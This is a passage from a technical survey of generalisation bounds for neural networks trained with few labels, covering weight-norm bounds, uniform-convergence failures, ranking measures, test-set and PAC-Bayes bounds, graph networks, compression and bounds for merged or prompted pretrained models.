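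Their bound has an adjustable exponent p for each layer. At p = 0 it counts the parameters of a low-rank matrix and ignores the size of the weights. Larger values of p allow many small singular values but bring back a power of the product of spectral norms. The bound holds for all choices of p simultaneously, so the best value can be chosen for each layer after training. At p close to 0, the number of labels required is of order

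width × rank × D²

apart from logarithmic factors. No product of norms remains, which is a great advantage for deep networks.

The formula still depends on width, however. For two layers of width 784 and rank 10, it gives about 31,000 labels before constants and logarithms, and at rank 1 it gives about 3,100. With 200 labels and two layers, the product of width and rank would have to be below 50, which is impossible for a network that takes 784 pixels as input. Reducing the images to 20 numbers first would allow a rank of at most 2, and the omitted constants could easily rule out even that.

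## Why weight-norm bounds fail to track observed error

A generalisation bound should be larger for a network that has memorised its labels than for one that has learned from them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that no bound based on the architecture alone can do this. They trained the same networks on the same CIFAR-10 images twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones, and kept the optimiser's settings unchanged. Without weight decay or distorted images, the accuracies in per cent were:

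| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 100.0 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 100.0 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

A larger Inception network also fitted 95.2% of 1.28 million random ImageNet labels from 1,000 classes.

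A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has the same value for true and random labels. It must hold for the random labels, where the gap between test and training error is about 0.90, so it is at least that large for the true labels, where Inception's gap is only 0.14. Rademacher complexity has the same problem, since it takes its largest possible value for a class that can fit every pattern of signs.

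This failure is worst when labels are scarce, because 20 random labels are easier to fit than 50,000. Weight decay does not reliably solve it. Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels with weight decay, although AlexNet did not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm generalises well without having a simple model class.

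Weight-norm bounds depend on the trained weights, so they can differ between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones. The normalised margins of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky did separate the two. But a smaller norm does not always mean a smaller error. When Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST with minimum-norm kernel models, preprocessing the images with wavelets raised the norm from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. The two norms are not strictly comparable, because the preprocessing changed the inputs.

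### Norms that grow with the number of examples

More training examples usually lower the test error, and a useful bound should fall with it. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter found that weight-norm bounds can rise instead. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights after each image. They stopped training when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, so networks trained on different numbers of images met the same standard.

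They then calculated the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues. Test error fell like m^(−0.43), while both bounds grew at least like m^0.68. The growth rates imply the following changes when the number of examples quadruples:

| Setting | Test error multiplied by | Bounds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, one image per update | 0.55 | 2.6 |
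| Depth 5, 32 images per update | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 neurons | 0.62 | 0.91 |

If the norms stayed fixed, the bounds would halve each time the training set size m quadrupled. The bounds rise because the norms in the numerator grow faster than √m. In the main experiment, the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, and the distance from initialisation grew at least like m^0.4. If the five layers contribute equally to the growth of the product, each spectral norm grows like m^0.2, so the ratio of distance to spectral norm also grows like m^0.2. The bounds multiply the product by this ratio and divide by √m. They should therefore grow with an exponent of 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is close to the measured 0.68.

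Nagarajan and Kolter tested several possible explanations:

- **The choice of margin.** Replacing the margin of 10 with the median training margin, which gives up on half of the training images, still left the bounds growing like m^0.48.
- **The loss function.** Cross-entropy pushes the weights towards infinity, but both norms also grew at least like m^0.3 with squared loss, which has a finite minimum.
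- **The centre of the class.** Two networks that started from the same weights but learned from different samples also ended up farther apart as m grew. No fixed centre would therefore keep the class small.
- **Spikes at the training points.** A network could have inflated margins there without a more complicated decision boundary. But the difference between average training and test margins fell like m^(−0.33), so spikes cannot explain why the bounds grew.

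With 16,384 training images, increasing the batch size (the number of images per update) lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, even though the test error rose slightly. The bounds therefore also ranked the batch sizes in the wrong order.

Rising bounds are a problem when the dataset grows. With only 20 labels, the bound may even benefit from smaller norms, because there is less to fit. But for a network of this depth and width, even the smallest possible spectral complexity term stays above 1 until there are about 3,000 labels, so with fewer labels the bound is vacuous whether or not the norms grow.

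### A linear classifier with no useful uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for some learning problems, no choice of norm would make a weight-norm bound track the observed error. Their main example is a linear classifier.

Each input consists of a signal x₁ and noise x₂. The signal equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise carries no information about the label. Its D coordinates are independent and normal, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32.

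The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 that raises y times the output on every example. The signal weights w₁ become 2mu, and the noise weights w₂ become the sum of y_i x₂ over the training examples. The classifier has learned the signal but also stored the noise of every example.

Take m = 20 and D = 20,480. Multiplied by the correct label, the output has three parts:

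| Input | Signal | Its own stored noise | Noise of the other examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | +32 | 0 ± 1 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | none | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | about −28 |

A positive total means a correct prediction. The training loss is zero, and the classifier gets a new example wrong only if a normal variable falls more than four standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. But if the noise in every training input changes sign while the signal and the label stay the same, it gets all 20 wrong.

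The reversed sample is as likely as the original because the normal distribution is symmetric, but it is a bad dataset for this classifier. A uniform bound may exclude only one set of samples, with total probability δ, for all classifiers, so it cannot exclude each classifier's bad dataset separately.

Suppose we exclude a set of samples with total probability at most δ = 0.05 and restrict the class to classifiers that training produces from the remaining samples. A random sample and its reversed version are each excluded with probability at most 0.05, so both remain for at least 90% of samples. The classifier learned from such a sample has an expected loss near 0 but a loss of 1 on the reversed sample. The uniform bound must hold for this classifier on the reversed sample, so it is at least about 1.

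The classifiers in this argument already have tiny expected loss, so restricting the class further to classifiers with that property does not help. A bound that varies with the classifier also fails, because about 90% of training samples lead to such a pair. In general, for δ below 1/4 and large enough D, the theorem gives a classifier with expected loss at most ε for which the tightest two-sided uniform bound is at least 1 − ε.

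The theorem's formal constants require more noise coordinates than this calculation does, about 244,000 for 20 examples, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Since D must grow slightly faster than m, the failure occurs more easily with few labels. The usual norm bound for linear classifiers illustrates this failure. The weight vector has length about 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margin is about 36, so the complexity term 2MB/(γ√m) is about 1.9 for any number of examples.

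### How far the theorem reaches

The proof uses a classifier whose loss on a sample is far above its expected loss. A generalisation guarantee only has to exclude the opposite error, a training loss far below the expected loss, so the theorem does not rule out one-sided uniform bounds. If every classifier in the class has expected loss at most ε, then no classifier's expected loss exceeds its training loss by more than ε, because losses are never negative. However, proving that the class has this property is as hard as the original problem.

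Standard tools also bound the gap in both directions. Random signs are symmetric, so a class with a large gap in either direction has a large Rademacher complexity. In the example, twice the average complexity is at least about 0.9. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the result to two common ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into a bound for a single network. As ε approaches zero, one of these bounds stays above about 0.22 and the other tends to a value of at least 1. A bound of 0.22 is informative but still far above the true error.

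A second way to avoid the problem is to bound a simpler classifier and compare it with the original. Setting w₂ to zero in the example leaves only the signal weights, for which a good bound exists. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this does not explain why the original classifier works, and that their theorem rules out extending the uniform bound to the original classifier.

Unlabelled inputs can also make the connection. Suppose the signal is a single coordinate known to the learner, so that only two simple classifiers are possible. With 20 labels, the bound for a finite class limits the simple classifier's error to 0.36. If the simple classifier agrees with the original on all of 10,000 fresh unlabelled inputs, Hoeffding's inequality limits their disagreement to 0.014. The original classifier's expected 0–1 loss is then at most about 0.37 at 95% confidence. This does not contradict the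 theorem, because it is not a uniform bound on the original classifier, but it requires knowing which coordinate carries the signal.

The linear problem has one artificial feature: the distance between the classes shrinks as m grows. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore also trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, the test error fell roughly like 1/√m. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. With radii of 1 and 2, it classified all the moved points correctly, so the argument no longer applied.

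For real images the failure remains a conjecture. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that gradient descent finds boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities near the training data. They leave open whether uniform bounds would work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) overstates the theorem by saying that any uniform bound over a fixed class must be vacuous in deep learning. Lei and Xie's uniform bound for shallow networks stayed below 1 on two real tasks.

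### Ranking networks by their norms

Even a vacuous bound could be useful if it ranked networks correctly. The covering radius often failed to rank labelled sets correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 measures ranked networks. They used three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), which gave 2,187 convolutional networks. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 to a cross-entropy of about 0.01, which fewer than 5% failed to reach, so that training loss alone would not reveal the ranking.

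For each measure they calculated Kendall's rank correlation with the gap between test and training error. It is 1 if the measure orders every pair of networks correctly, −1 if it reverses every pair, and 0 if the two are unrelated. They also calculated it among networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings:

| Measure | All pairs | Only depth differs | Average over the seven settings |
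|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.43 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | 0.53 | −0.34 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.91 | −0.15 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The spectral bound ordered only about 23% of pairs of networks correctly, much worse than guessing. Deeper networks generalised better in this experiment, but their bound values were higher. Dropout also contributed to the misordering, because increasing it tended to reduce the generalisation gap but increase the norms.

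The path norm ordered about 69% of pairs of networks correctly. A measure based only on depth would have done almost as well over all pairs, with a correlation of 0.36, but its average correlation over the seven settings would have been only 0.11. The path norm's positive correlation for every setting is therefore better evidence than its overall score. Yet a measure that ranks networks fairly well can still give a useless bound, as the path norm did for ResNet18.

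Sharpness did best. It measures the smallest change to the weights, relative to their size, that raises the training error to 10%. PAC-Bayes bounds use a related idea, the effect of random changes to the weights.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) point out in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages can hide complete failures. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training-set sizes, and compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. They scored each measure by its error rate under the worst change of settings. By this standard, no measure did better than chance, and every measure got the direction of the change in generalisation completely wrong in at least one case.

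The effects of changing width and depth were hard for all measures to predict, though some measures based on PAC-Bayes bounds predicted them in many cases. Norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed. Most measures also predicted the effect of training-set size well, which seems to conflict with the rising bounds on MNIST. Batch size may explain part of the difference, because those bounds fell when the batch size was 32.

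Neither comparison is direct evidence about networks trained on 20 or 200 labels. Jiang and colleagues did not vary the number of training images, and a measure that correctly ranks networks trained on tens of thousands of images may not correctly rank networks trained on 20.

### Why no measure can be tight everywhere

These experiments do not rule out a better measure. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar and colleagues prove that no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained network can be uniformly tight for overparameterised models. A uniformly tight bound is close to the expected loss for every learning algorithm and every distribution.

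Suppose a million equally likely inputs are each labelled by a fair coin flip, and a sample of 20 is drawn. One algorithm ignores the sample and always outputs the same labelling, which happens to be the true one. Another copies the 20 observed labels and guesses the rest with new coin flips. In both cases, the sample contains 20 random inputs, and the classifier is a random labelling that agrees with their labels. A bound computed only from the sample and the classifier therefore has the same distribution of values in both cases.

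The expected 0–1 loss, however, is 0 for the first algorithm and about 0.5 for the second. Any single estimate is therefore off by at least about 0.25 for one of them. An upper bound that is valid for both must be at least about 0.5, so it overestimates the first algorithm's loss by at least that much. The argument works for any sample much smaller than the number of possible inputs, so it applies to learning from few labels.

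A bound can avoid this problem in some cases by using knowledge of the algorithm. If the algorithm always outputs the same classifier, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that becomes tight as the sample grows. But Gastpar and colleagues also prove that if an overparameterised algorithm learns certain collections of distributions well, even a bound that uses knowledge of the algorithm cannot be uniformly tight. Their follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2024), relates tightness to how much the algorithm's loss still varies once the information available to the bound is known. Algorithms whose loss changes little when the sample changes slightly have tight bounds.

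Assumptions about the distribution can also avoid these results. For instance, if the labels must change slowly with the input, the coin flips in the example may no longer be possible. The results also do not exclude an informative bound for a particular network, since they concern bounds that must be tight for every algorithm or distribution under consideration.

### Bounding only the networks that training visits

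Current work on worst-case bounds lets the class depend on the sample. Leroux and colleagues survey bounds that cover only the weight settings visited during training on the sample at hand. The worst gap between expected and training loss along this path is then at most of order

√((complexity of the path + dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / m)

This avoids the problem in the linear example. The reversed sample produces a different path, so the bound does not require comparing that sample with the classifier learned from the original one.

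Measures of the training path's complexity include the lifetime sum and the magnitude. The lifetime sum is the sum of the branch lengths, each raised to a chosen power, of the shortest tree connecting all visited weight settings. The magnitude is the effective number of distinct settings at a resolution s. For two settings at distance t, it is 2/(1 + exp(−st)), which rises from 1 when they coincide towards 2 as they move apart. A path that stays in one small region is therefore simple even if the network has millions of weights.

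The drawback is the data-dependence term, which measures how much the path reveals about the sample. Leroux and colleagues describe it as practically impossible to calculate for the usual optimisers. In some versions it can be infinite, for example when training is deterministic, the inputs are continuous and each sample leads to different weights.

*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) replaces this term with a stability constant β, which limits how much the losses along the path can change when one training example changes. For a loss of at most 1, the version with the lifetime sum limits the average worst gap to

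β^(1/3) × (4 + a term that grows with the lifetime sum)

Even if the path were a single point, the bound would be 4β^(1/3). With β = 1/m, this is about 1.5 at 20 labels and 0.68 at 200, and it is less than 1 only with more than 64 labels. The bound also applies to an average over samples, whereas a 95% guarantee would cover the learner's own sample.

The random-label experiment limits this approach too. The constant β must hold for every sample, including randomly labelled ones. A network that memorises coin-flip labels has an average gap of about 0.5, so either β or the complexity of its path on those labels must be large enough to allow that gap. If β is large, the bound for the true labels is larger too. Leroux and colleagues compare the bounds by their terms and assumptions and report no measured values, so their survey offers no evidence that any of these bounds is informative for a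 network trained on 20 or 200 labels.

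## Test-set and PAC-Bayes bounds at small sample sizes

The simplest guarantee for a network trained on few labels comes from testing it on labelled examples held out from training. This guarantee holds whatever the network's weights and needs no assumption about how class probabilities change between inputs.

### The exact test-set bound

Suppose a network classifies 30 random test points without an error. If its expected 0–1 loss is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% at p = 0.095 and less for any larger p. The expected loss is therefore at most 9.5% with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 22%, because it allows for as much variance as if the network were wrong half the time, and a good network's error count varies much less.

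If the network makes e errors on k test points, the bound is the largest p at which e or fewer errors still have probability at least δ. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, call this the binomial tail bound, and no test-set bound for the 0–1 loss is tighter. A common simplification, the Chernoff bound, is the largest p that satisfies

kl(e/k, p) ≤ ln(1/δ) / k

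where kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far apart two error rates are. For 30 test points at 95% confidence, the three bounds are, in per cent:

| Errors | Binomial | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 22.3 |
| 1 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 32.3 |

The network can't train on the 30 test labels, so someone with 40 labels would have only ten left for training. With 20 labels, testing on half of them gives a bound of at least 26%, even if the network makes no errors. Retraining on all the labels afterwards would probably improve the network, but the bound wouldn't apply to the retrained network.

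### The PAC-Bayes bound with 30 labels

A PAC-Bayes bound can use every label for both training and the guarantee. It applies to a random network that draws new weights for each prediction from the posterior, Q, which may depend on the labelled points in any way. The prior, P, is a distribution over weights that is fixed before those points are seen.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far the posterior Q has moved from the prior P. It is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. If P is uniform over 1,000 networks and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the weights are independent and normal with standard deviation σ under both P and Q, the divergence is the squared distance between the two means divided by 2σ².

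One of the tightest standard versions holds for every posterior at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

kl(training loss of Q, expected loss of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m

For a fixed network, the average of exp(m × kl(training loss, expected loss)) over samples is at most 2√m. The prior P does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds after also averaging over networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P is at most 2√m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ over samples. A general inequality then bounds the average of m × kl over Q by KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average over P. Because kl is convex, its value at the Q-averaged training and expected losses is at most its average over Q.

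With m = 30, 95% confidence and zero training loss, the bound on the expected loss is 1 − exp(−(KL + 5.39)/30):

| Divergence | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

If training moves each of 1,000 weights by one standard deviation of the prior, the divergence is 500 and the bound differs from 1 only in the eighth decimal place. With few labels, the prior must therefore put high probability on networks that suit the task. One way to obtain such a prior is to fit it to some of the labels and calculate the bound on the rest, though the posterior may still depend on all the labels.

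### Which bound is tighter

Foong and colleagues investigated how tight both kinds of bound could be on datasets of about 30 to 60 points. They generated artificial two-class tasks with a single input by thresholding random smooth functions. On 80,000 of these tasks, they trained neural networks to turn a small dataset into a prior and a posterior with the lowest possible PAC-Bayes bound. They also learned the function that replaces kl in the formula. For the test-set bounds, they trained a separate learner to minimise the test loss. They compared the bounds on 1,024 new tasks at 90% confidence. Nobody could tune a bound this way with only a single small dataset, so the results are closer to a best case than to normal practice.

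The best PAC-Bayes bounds, with 40% of the labels used for the prior, were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial test-set bound was even tighter, with 40% of the labels used for training and 60% for testing, but its classifier had roughly double the expected loss of the PAC-Bayes classifier at the same split. A learner with 30 labels may therefore have to accept a looser bound to get a classifier with lower expected loss.

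Part of the gap comes from the PAC-Bayes proof. If the posterior equals the prior, the network has learned nothing from the labels, so they could serve as a test set. The PAC-Bayes formula still contains the term ln(2√m), which raises the bound for 30 labels with no errors from 9.5% to 16%. Foong and colleagues prove that replacing kl with another convex function cannot, on average, tighten the bound more than removing this term would. Even without the term, the formula would only match the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial bound when there are any errors.

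They left open whether the term can be removed in general. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) removes it for a finite class with a uniform prior. For 50 networks, 30 labels and no training errors, this lowers the bound from 0.27 to 0.21, but the older union-bound argument also gives 0.21. With a non-uniform prior, the new bound depends on the network with the lowest prior probability, even if training never selects it.

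*Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) reports the opposite result. After removing at least 75% of the training data from four datasets, its PAC-Bayes method gave clearly tighter bounds than ordinary training with a test set. The two findings are compatible because the 2021 paper compares two practical ways of training a network, while Foong and colleagues optimised the learner separately for each type of bound.

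### Distance to a group of test nodes

Ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds assume that labelled and new points come from the same distribution. *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) drops this assumption for nodes in a graph. The labelled nodes and the group of test nodes can be any two sets, and the bound contains a term for the distance between them.

Let r be the largest distance from any node in the group to its nearest labelled node, measured between features averaged over neighbours. For a network with D layers after the averaging, the expected 0–1 loss on the group is at most the share of labelled nodes with margin at most γ, plus a term of order

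μCr + width × (sum of squared Frobenius norms) × (8r/γ)^(2/D) / m^a + terms that vanish as m grows

where a is some number between 0 and 1/4. The first part is the familiar product of the Lipschitz constant of the class probabilities, the number of classes and a covering radius. The second combines distance with the size of the weights. It shrinks slowly, since 140 labels divide it by less than 3.5. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified and holds only for large enough m, so it gives no number for a particular network.

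Besides slowly changing class probabilities, the theorem assumes that:

- labels are independent once the averaged features are known;
- the network does all its averaging first, which excludes the usual GCN;
- each labelled node has equally many group members within distance r, and no group member is that close to two labelled nodes;
- for networks drawn from the prior, the loss on the group rarely exceeds the loss on the labelled nodes by much;
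- the weights and averaged features stay bounded as m grows.

A single distant node can violate the third assumption. For example, if the labelled nodes are at 0 and 1 and the group consists of nodes at −2 and 1.1, then r = 2 and the node at 1.1 is within r of both labelled nodes. Ma and colleagues say the assumption is stronger than necessary but keep it because it simplifies the analysis.

The experiments support the link between distance and accuracy. With 20 labelled nodes per class, Ma and colleagues sorted 1,000 test nodes by distance to the nearest labelled node and split them into five equal groups. Accuracy fell from the nearest group to the farthest for four types of graph network on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with one exception on Cora. Sorting by the number of steps along the graph gave a similar trend, but sorting by measures of a node's importance, such as its number of neighbours,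 mostly did not. Distance therefore helps predict which nodes a given network will misclassify, even though the covering radius was unreliable for choosing between labelled sets.

The experiments also used 500 labels for validation. If those labels had instead been kept as an untouched test set, they alone would limit the expected loss to within 0.055 of the measured error at 95% confidence.

*Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the distance between two nodes' averaged features can miss an important difference in their homophily ratios, the share of each node's neighbours that have the same label as the node. Suppose nodes of class A have feature +1 and nodes of class B have feature −1. A class A node with 80% of its neighbours in its own class has an average neighbour feature of 0.6, and so does a class B node with 20% of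 its neighbours in its own class. The distance between these averages is zero, although the two nodes have different labels.

Their bound adds a second term, proportional to the difference in homophily ratio between the test group and the labelled nodes. The proof assumes an artificial graph model in which each class has normally distributed features and edges form with fixed probabilities. Calculating a node's homophily ratio requires the labels of the node and its neighbours, most of which are missing when labels are scarce.

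On four real graphs, accuracy fell clearly as the sum of the feature distance and the difference in homophily ratio increased. The trend was weaker for either measure alone. With the homophily difference, for example, accuracy showed no clear order across the three groups closest to the labelled nodes on any of the four graphs. A GCN reached 89.2% accuracy on PubMed when the training and test nodes were split at random, but 51.0% when it trained on nodes with the common neighbour pattern and was tested on the rest. A test-set bound from a random sample would not reveal the low accuracy on such a group, since it bounds only the average loss over all nodes.

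### From random networks to compressed ones

PAC-Bayes bounds can be informative for real networks when labels are plentiful. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy searched directly for the posterior with the smallest bound in 2017 and obtained an informative bound for a random three-layer network on MNIST. In *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019), Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari trained random networks by minimising such bounds. On MNIST, they obtained an error bound of about 2.3% and a test error of about 1.4%.

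Compression gives a guarantee for a single network. If a code fixed before seeing the data describes the trained network in b bits, the earlier bound for a class of N networks applies with N = 2^b. With L = 1 and 95% confidence, the one-sided version keeps the gap between expected and training loss below 1 only if the description is at most 53 bits with 20 labels, or 572 bits with 200. A single 32-bit weight would take up more than half of the 53 bits.

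*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) traces how researchers shortened these descriptions. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used the code length of compressed networks. Lotfi and colleagues later restricted training to a few directions in weight space and rounded the result, and in 2024 they extended the method to language models. All these guarantees cover the compressed network and may not hold for the original.

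Bazinet and colleagues close this gap with unlabelled data. They bound the expected loss of a second network, the surrogate, and add a binomial bound on how often it disagrees with the original. They applied this at 99% confidence to a convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.5% and to a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%. The bounds on the original networks' error, in per cent, were:

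| Basis of the surrogate's guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| Compression | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| Trained on a subset chosen by the Pick-To-Learn algorithm | 3.9 | 57.1 |
| Best of the other chosen subsets | 21.5 | 81.7 |

A weight-norm bound on the same MNIST network was about 300 million per cent. The best results came from a plain test-set bound on the surrogate. Choosing the training subset instead of drawing it at random weakened the guarantee, because the bound must then allow for every subset the algorithm could have chosen. This matters more with few labels. If an algorithm chooses 20 of 200 labelled points for training, the bound exceeds the surrogate's error on the other 180 by 0.46 at 95% confidence. If the 20 are drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality adds only 0.09.

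The compression result also depends on labels that the bound does not count. The MNIST surrogate was first trained on 20% of the training set, and only a later adjustment to it was compressed, to about 0.04 kilobytes, or 320 bits. With 200 labels, even 320 bits would make the bound 0.75 higher than the training loss.

### Pretrained models with about 100 labels

When only about 100 labels are available, most of the learning has to happen on other data. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (Kim, Gouk and colleagues, 2025) starts from seven versions of CLIP, each trained on a different dataset. CLIP is an image model with about 88 million weights. For a new dataset, the method combines the seven versions by taking a weighted sum of their weights. In the simplest case, training only has to find one coefficient per version, so seven numbers in total, however large the models are.

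The prior gives each model a merging weight of 1/7, with a variance of 0.05. Changing one merging weight by 0.5 therefore adds only 0.5²/(2 × 0.05) = 2.5 to the divergence. A more flexible version uses separate merging weights for each layer. With these, the ordinary training objective gave vacuous bounds on every dataset, so Kim and colleagues fitted a prior to half of the 100 labels and calculated the bound on the other half. The two versions gave these results:

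| Dataset | One weight per model: test error | Bound | Weights per layer: test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| EuroSAT | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| SVHN | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

These bounds are informative with far fewer labels than the weight-norm bounds need, mostly because of the source models. For MNIST, the source models include one trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, which also contains images of digits. The table covers only the five of eight datasets on which merging worked.

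In the layer-wise version, PAC-Bayes adds little to what a test set provides. The MNIST bound of 0.309 is almost exactly what the formula gives for 50 labels, a training error of 0.08 and a divergence of zero, assuming the 97.5% confidence that the paper's other figures imply. The posterior had therefore hardly moved from the prior, and the second half of the labels served as a test set. A single network with four errors on 50 test labels has a lower binomial bound, 0.19, at the same confidence. However, Kim and colleagues report that, with one merging weight per model, fitting a prior to half the labels usually gave better guarantees than training on half and testing on the rest.

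Kim and colleagues also merged versions of Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, using 100 labelled examples for each of 15 reasoning tasks. All 15 bounds were below 1 and lower than those reported for the original model. But the original model was not fitted to the 100 examples, so they can serve as a test set for it. On Hyperbaton, a task about the order of adjectives, it made 21 errors, which gives a binomial bound of 0.30 at 97.5% confidence. The reported bounds are 0.40 for the original model and 0.36 for the merged one. The original model's binomial bound is also lower than the merged model's bound on two other tasks. On the remaining 12, merging reduced the error enough to give the merged model the lower bound.

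A learner can also leave the model unchanged and optimise only its prompt, the written instruction that precedes each input. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use a language model as the prior, which gives natural-sounding prompts a higher probability. For a single chosen prompt, the divergence is minus the logarithm of its prior probability. They tested this on hate-speech detection with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 150 to 300 labelled comments.

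Telling the language model what the prompt was for made suitable prompts more likely. The best bound at 90% confidence was 0.468, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a divergence of 17.4 and a test error of 0.112. With an uninformed prior, the best bound was 0.882. Optimising for accuracy alone produced a long prompt with a divergence of 83.3, a bound of 1.63 and a test error of 0.141. The differences in test error are within the margin of uncertainty.

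A prompt written without looking at the labels needs only a binomial test-set bound, not a PAC-Bayes bound. The handwritten prompt in the same experiment was wrong on at most 20% of the labelled comments it was scored on. An error rate of 20% on 160 comments would give a bound of 0.25 at 90% confidence, about half the best PAC-Bayes bound.
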